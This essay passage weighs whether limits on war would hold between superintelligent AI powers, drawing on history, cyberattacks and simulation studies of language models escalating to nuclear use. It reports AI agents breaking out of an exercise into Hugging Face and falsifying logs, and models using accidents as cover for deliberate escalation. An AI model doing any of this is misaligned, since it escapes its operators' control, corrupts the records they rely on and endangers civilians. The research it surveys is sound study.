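The hospital ships in the Falklands avoided this problem because the Red Cross supervised their zone, which was on the open sea, where they did not hamper military operations. Shelters on remote islands, with nothing of military value nearby, could copy part of that arrangement. Finding a supervisor would be harder, since two superintelligent powers might not trust any human organisation to detect the other's deception. They could try to jointly build an AI inspector that reported only whether a shelter contained anything military. Nobody has tested such an inspector,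 and each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with it.

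## Whether limits on war have held, and whether they would hold between AI powers

In the Second World War, the armies fighting in Europe almost never used poison gas against each other, even though both sides had large stocks and had used it heavily in the First World War. The limit on bombing civilians did not hold. In September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the governments at war not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany all agreed. Germany was bombing Warsaw within weeks, and a year later Britain and Germany were bombing each other's cities.

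### Why armies withheld gas but bombed cities

Fear of retaliation alone does not explain the restraint on gas, because British and German leaders could also expect retaliation for bombing and bombed anyway. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath*, a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on gas in the Second World War, calls this a paradox and asks why people feared gas so much more than other weapons.

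In *Cooperation under Fire*, the political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1995) compares gas, the bombing of civilians and submarine attacks on civilian ships, all of which governments had tried to restrict. He argues that each military had its own culture, a settled idea of how to fight a war, which shaped what its government wanted.

The leaders of Britain's air force had believed since the 1920s that bombing could win a war by itself, and Britain soon gave up its limit on bombing. Germany's navy valued submarine raids on merchant ships and broke the limit on them before Britain, whose admirals cared more about battleships. Neither army was keen on gas, which slowed attackers as well as defenders, so the limit on gas lasted.

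Culture also affected how militaries reacted to accidents. According to Wikisum's *Military culture and inadvertent escalation in World War II*, a set of anonymous student notes on an article by Legro, a military will seize on an accident that suits the kind of war it already wants to fight. In August 1940, German bombers hit London, apparently by mistake. British aircraft bombed Berlin the next night, and Germany began its main bombing campaign against London two weeks later. In December 1943, a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas. The gas killed more than 80 servicemen and an unknown number of civilians, but neither side treated this as the start of a chemical war.

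Legro's explanation rests on only a few cases, and there were other reasons for restraint. Soldiers had gas masks, so gas was likely to be less effective than in 1915. German leaders also misjudged which weapons the Allies had. Germany had nerve agents far deadlier than any Allied gas, but in 1943 an expert told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too. A superintelligent power with better spies might have learned the truth and lost one reason for restraint.

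The limit on using gas protected only people whose side could retaliate. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 and Japan used it in China, both against armies that had little or none of their own. Germany murdered more than two million people with gas in its camps but did not use it on the battlefield. Bystanders in a war between AI powers would also be unable to retaliate.

If Legro is right, the limits most likely to hold between AI powers are those on weapons that neither has planned to use. A power that had spent years preparing to attack electrical grids would probably find a reason to attack them. One with no plans for germ warfare might not retaliate after an accidental release of a pathogen. But the armed forces Legro studied took decades to form their habits. An AI system might revise all its war plans in an afternoon, so its current plans would be a poor guide to what it would do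 a month later.

### Korea and the proxy wars

In the Korean War, the great powers kept some limits even while their soldiers were killing each other. They did not extend the war to China or Japan, and they hid part of the fighting. Soviet pilots flew fighters with Chinese and North Korean markings. American officials knew but kept quiet, partly because the public might have demanded attacks on the Soviet Union.

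These limits did little to protect Koreans. American aircraft dropped about 635,000 tons of bombs, more than in the whole Pacific war. By the end of the war, 18 of North Korea's 22 largest cities were at least half destroyed. In May 1953, American pilots broke dams that watered the country's rice fields. Two to three million Koreans probably died, most of them civilians.

Later in the Cold War, the superpowers often fought through others. In a proxy war, an outside power arms or pays somebody else to fight its rival or its rival's allies. The Soviet Union armed North Vietnam against the United States, and the United States armed the Afghans who fought the Soviet army. In Angola, both superpowers backed local armies, and Cuba and South Africa sent troops. The figures for local deaths are rough estimates, since nobody made a full count in any of these countries:

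| War | American and Soviet military deaths | Local deaths | Share of the local population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–53 | 37,000 | 2–3 million | 7–10% |
| Vietnam, 1965–75 | 58,000 | 1–3 million | 3–8% |
| Afghanistan, 1979–89 | 15,000 | 0.6–2 million | 5–15% |
| Angola, 1975–2002 | Very few | At least 0.5 million | About 7% |

These wars killed almost nobody inside the United States or the Soviet Union, and the superpowers took care to keep it that way. When Afghan fighters raided Soviet territory in 1987, Moscow threatened Pakistan, which had helped organise the raids, and Pakistan stopped them.

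A similar bargain between AI powers could leave out most of humanity. If the United States and China agreed to spare each other's territory completely, the agreement would cover about 1.75 billion people. The other 6.5 billion, nearly four in five, would live where the two could still fight. They would not all be in danger at once, but none would have a say in where the fighting took place.

The United States left Vietnam and the Soviet Union left Afghanistan partly because of their own losses, which were small compared with those of the local people. A sponsor that sent only machines would not face that pressure.

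### Four cyberattacks

Limiting a war to computers might spare people altogether. The best-known cyberattacks on physical equipment and businesses give some idea of how much harm such a war might do:

| Attack | Effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Broke about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant | Months |
| Ukraine's grid, December 2015 | Cut off power to about 225,000 customers | One to six hours |
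| Ukraine's grid, December 2016 | Cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's power | About an hour |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Wiped computers at companies around the world, at a cost of about $10 billion | Days to months |

None of these attacks is known to have killed anyone directly. Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have made, spread to about 100,000 computers, but its designers wrote it to damage only equipment set up like Iran's, and it did almost nothing elsewhere. Engineers at the plant replaced the broken centrifuges, and Iran was soon enriching uranium faster than before.

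In 2015, hackers working for Russia opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies, and workers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Some analysts think that in a 2016 attack the hackers also tried to disable the devices that protect equipment from surges, so that engineers would damage the grid when they turned it back on, but that part failed.

NotPetya is the clearest case of a cyberattack spreading beyond its target. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it then copied itself from one computer to the next. It reached firms with an office in Ukraine and a poorly protected network. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. Maersk recovered faster because a power cut in Ghana had taken one vital server offline before the attack. NotPetya also disrupted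 American hospitals and the Russian oil company Rosneft.

The White House estimated the total cost of NotPetya at $10 billion, about as much as a large hurricane might cost a single region, but very little compared with the cost of a war. Stuxnet and NotPetya were both made by people working for governments, but only Stuxnet's makers took great care to limit the damage. A combatant in a hurry might act more like NotPetya's makers.

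### Whether cyberattacks replace force or lead to it

Most research suggests that cyberattacks between states rarely lead to armed force. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness collected data on cyber operations between rival states from 2000 onwards and found that few brought any concession from the victim and that serious escalation was rare. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared cyberattacks with the fighting in eastern Ukraine after 2014 and found that the attacks had little or no effect on the fighting, and that the hackers struggled to keep up with events at the front.

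People may also see cyberattacks as a separate and milder kind of conflict. In survey experiments by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a physical attack, even when the two did similar damage. This is some evidence that the line between hacking and bombing is a focal point in Schelling's sense.

Sometimes a government uses a cyberattack in place of force. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off an air strike, and the United States attacked Iranian military computers. A cyberattack can also support force. About an hour before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russia disabled a satellite network that Ukraine's army used. In May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using, though the two sides were already exchanging fire.

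All this evidence comes from attacks that did modest damage. If victims held back because the attacks were small, rather than because they were digital, their restraint is much less reassuring about a war between AI powers. The 2015 hackers spent months inside the Ukrainian companies' networks to cause a blackout of a few hours. A superintelligent power might prepare thousands of such attacks at once.

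### Language models in simulated crises

Nobody can test how superintelligent powers would behave in a crisis, but several groups have tested language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, one model controlled eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing each nation's daily moves from 27 options that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes.

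All five models showed some escalation, often suddenly, even when the simulation began without a conflict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. According to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the most aggressive and unpredictable model was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback, a step companies use to make models safer. The models are now far out of date, so these results are mostly of historical interest.

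*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a longer contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 or so actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a side's choice with a more violent one, and the other side could not tell that this was an accident.

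Payne distinguishes tactical nuclear weapons, which the models could use on the battlefield, from strategic strikes on the enemy's homeland. The figures give the share of each model's games in which it reached each level:

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
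| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These results give little reason to hope that a conspicuous line will keep a war limited. All three models treated the first use of nuclear weapons as a special threshold, but they usually crossed it. When one side took nuclear action, its opponent backed down to a less violent level only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. Claude did keep to one limit, as it never started an all-out nuclear war.

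In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. When the game had a known final turn, it used them every time. In one game it chose a nuclear campaign that it described as strictly limited to military targets in the disputed area, but the game's accident rule turned this into all-out nuclear war. The same rule caused GPT-5.2's only other all-out war, so only Gemini chose one deliberately.

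Accounts of the study differ on what its headline figure of 95% measures. King's College London, where Payne works, says models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, say tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. Both could be right, because the table gives figures for each model, while a game counts towards the 95% if either side used a weapon.

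Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got much milder results by asking single questions. They wrote 76 crisis scenarios and asked eight models which of five options a nuclear-armed state should choose. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers, though the models recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

A low rate for each decision can still add up over a long crisis. If the chance of nuclear use is *p* for each decision and a crisis involves *n* of them, the chance that somebody uses a nuclear weapon is

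1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with both sides choosing each turn, for about 32 decisions per game. If those decisions were independent, a *p* of 2% would give about 48%. That is only half of what Payne's games produced, and most of the models in the benchmark had a *p* below 2%. Decisions in a real crisis would not be independent, since one violent act tends to provoke another. The design of the games must explain much of the gap.

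The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the crisis questions. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

### How realistic the simulations are

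These results are hard to judge without knowing what people would do in the same position. *Human vs. Machine* compares language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap. The researchers gave six models the same briefings and choices as groups of students at American universities, in simulations about Taiwan, the Arctic, the Middle East and a wildfire. The models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Every model chose more severe actions in the second round, but the students escalated too. The models usually justified their choices in the language of cooperation and stability, so a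 model's stated aims may not reliably show how far it will escalate.

The goals that researchers set also matter. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states played by AI. When the players chose their own aims, the crisis ended without a war, even when one side had new nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. Because they ran each version only a few times and also let the players write their own moves, they do not know which difference from Payne's design mattered most.

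A power already at war has an aim its enemy opposes, so the third version is closest to the wars considered here. The first two give more reason to hope that AI systems would not start such a war.

Panda and Reddie suspect that the models' training texts are part of the cause. Published writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve, and covers much less about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. They also call it a category error to treat games between language models as evidence about wars between people. That objection is good if human leaders will make the decisions, but weaker for a war between AI systems, where the behaviour of machines is what matters. Even so, today's chatbots may have little in common with a superintelligence.

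Simple instructions and settings can make models more restrained. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated a version of Rivera's simulation with one small model. Asking it to think about ways to reduce tension before each move cut its average escalation score by 57%, and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Making its answers less random cut the score by 48%. They conclude that it is too early to call for restricting these models in national security work.

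The results come from ten runs of each version. They do show that an operator who wants restraint can get more of it, but the same method would presumably work for an operator who wanted aggression. An enemy could not easily find out which instructions a system had received. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nobody can currently verify whether an advanced model would escalate a conflict catastrophically, so an arms control agreement on such models would be unenforceable.

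### When AI agents go beyond their orders

Limits between governments also depend on each government controlling its own forces. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in July 2026, during what was supposed to be a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI systems. The agents falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. The article also reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

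The two incidents show that an AI operation can go well beyond the limits its operators set, though neither involved a military system, and two cases are too few to show how often this would happen in a war. If military agents exceeded their limits in the same way against an enemy's hospital network, they could set off retaliation that neither government wanted, as undisciplined soldiers have done in past wars.

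### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to prepare for this kind of accident. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the first formal talks, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and wanted to discuss export controls. But that November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

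In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks and to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American statement refers to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, but "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, and the Chinese statement calls it an AI dialogue.

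The channel does not yet seem to be working. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). One analyst told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

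Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. The promise is also narrow. A person could approve the start of an operation and leave thousands of later decisions to machines, or approve whatever the machines recommended because there was no time to check it.

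A working channel would be most useful just after an accident, when one side needed to tell the other that it had not ordered an attack, but the other side would still have to believe it. In Payne's games, a model whose move had become more violent by accident sometimes used the accident as cover for deliberate escalation. A real government might suspect the same trick and ask for proof, such as the logs of the system responsible. The logs would be poor evidence if the system had altered them, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to do.
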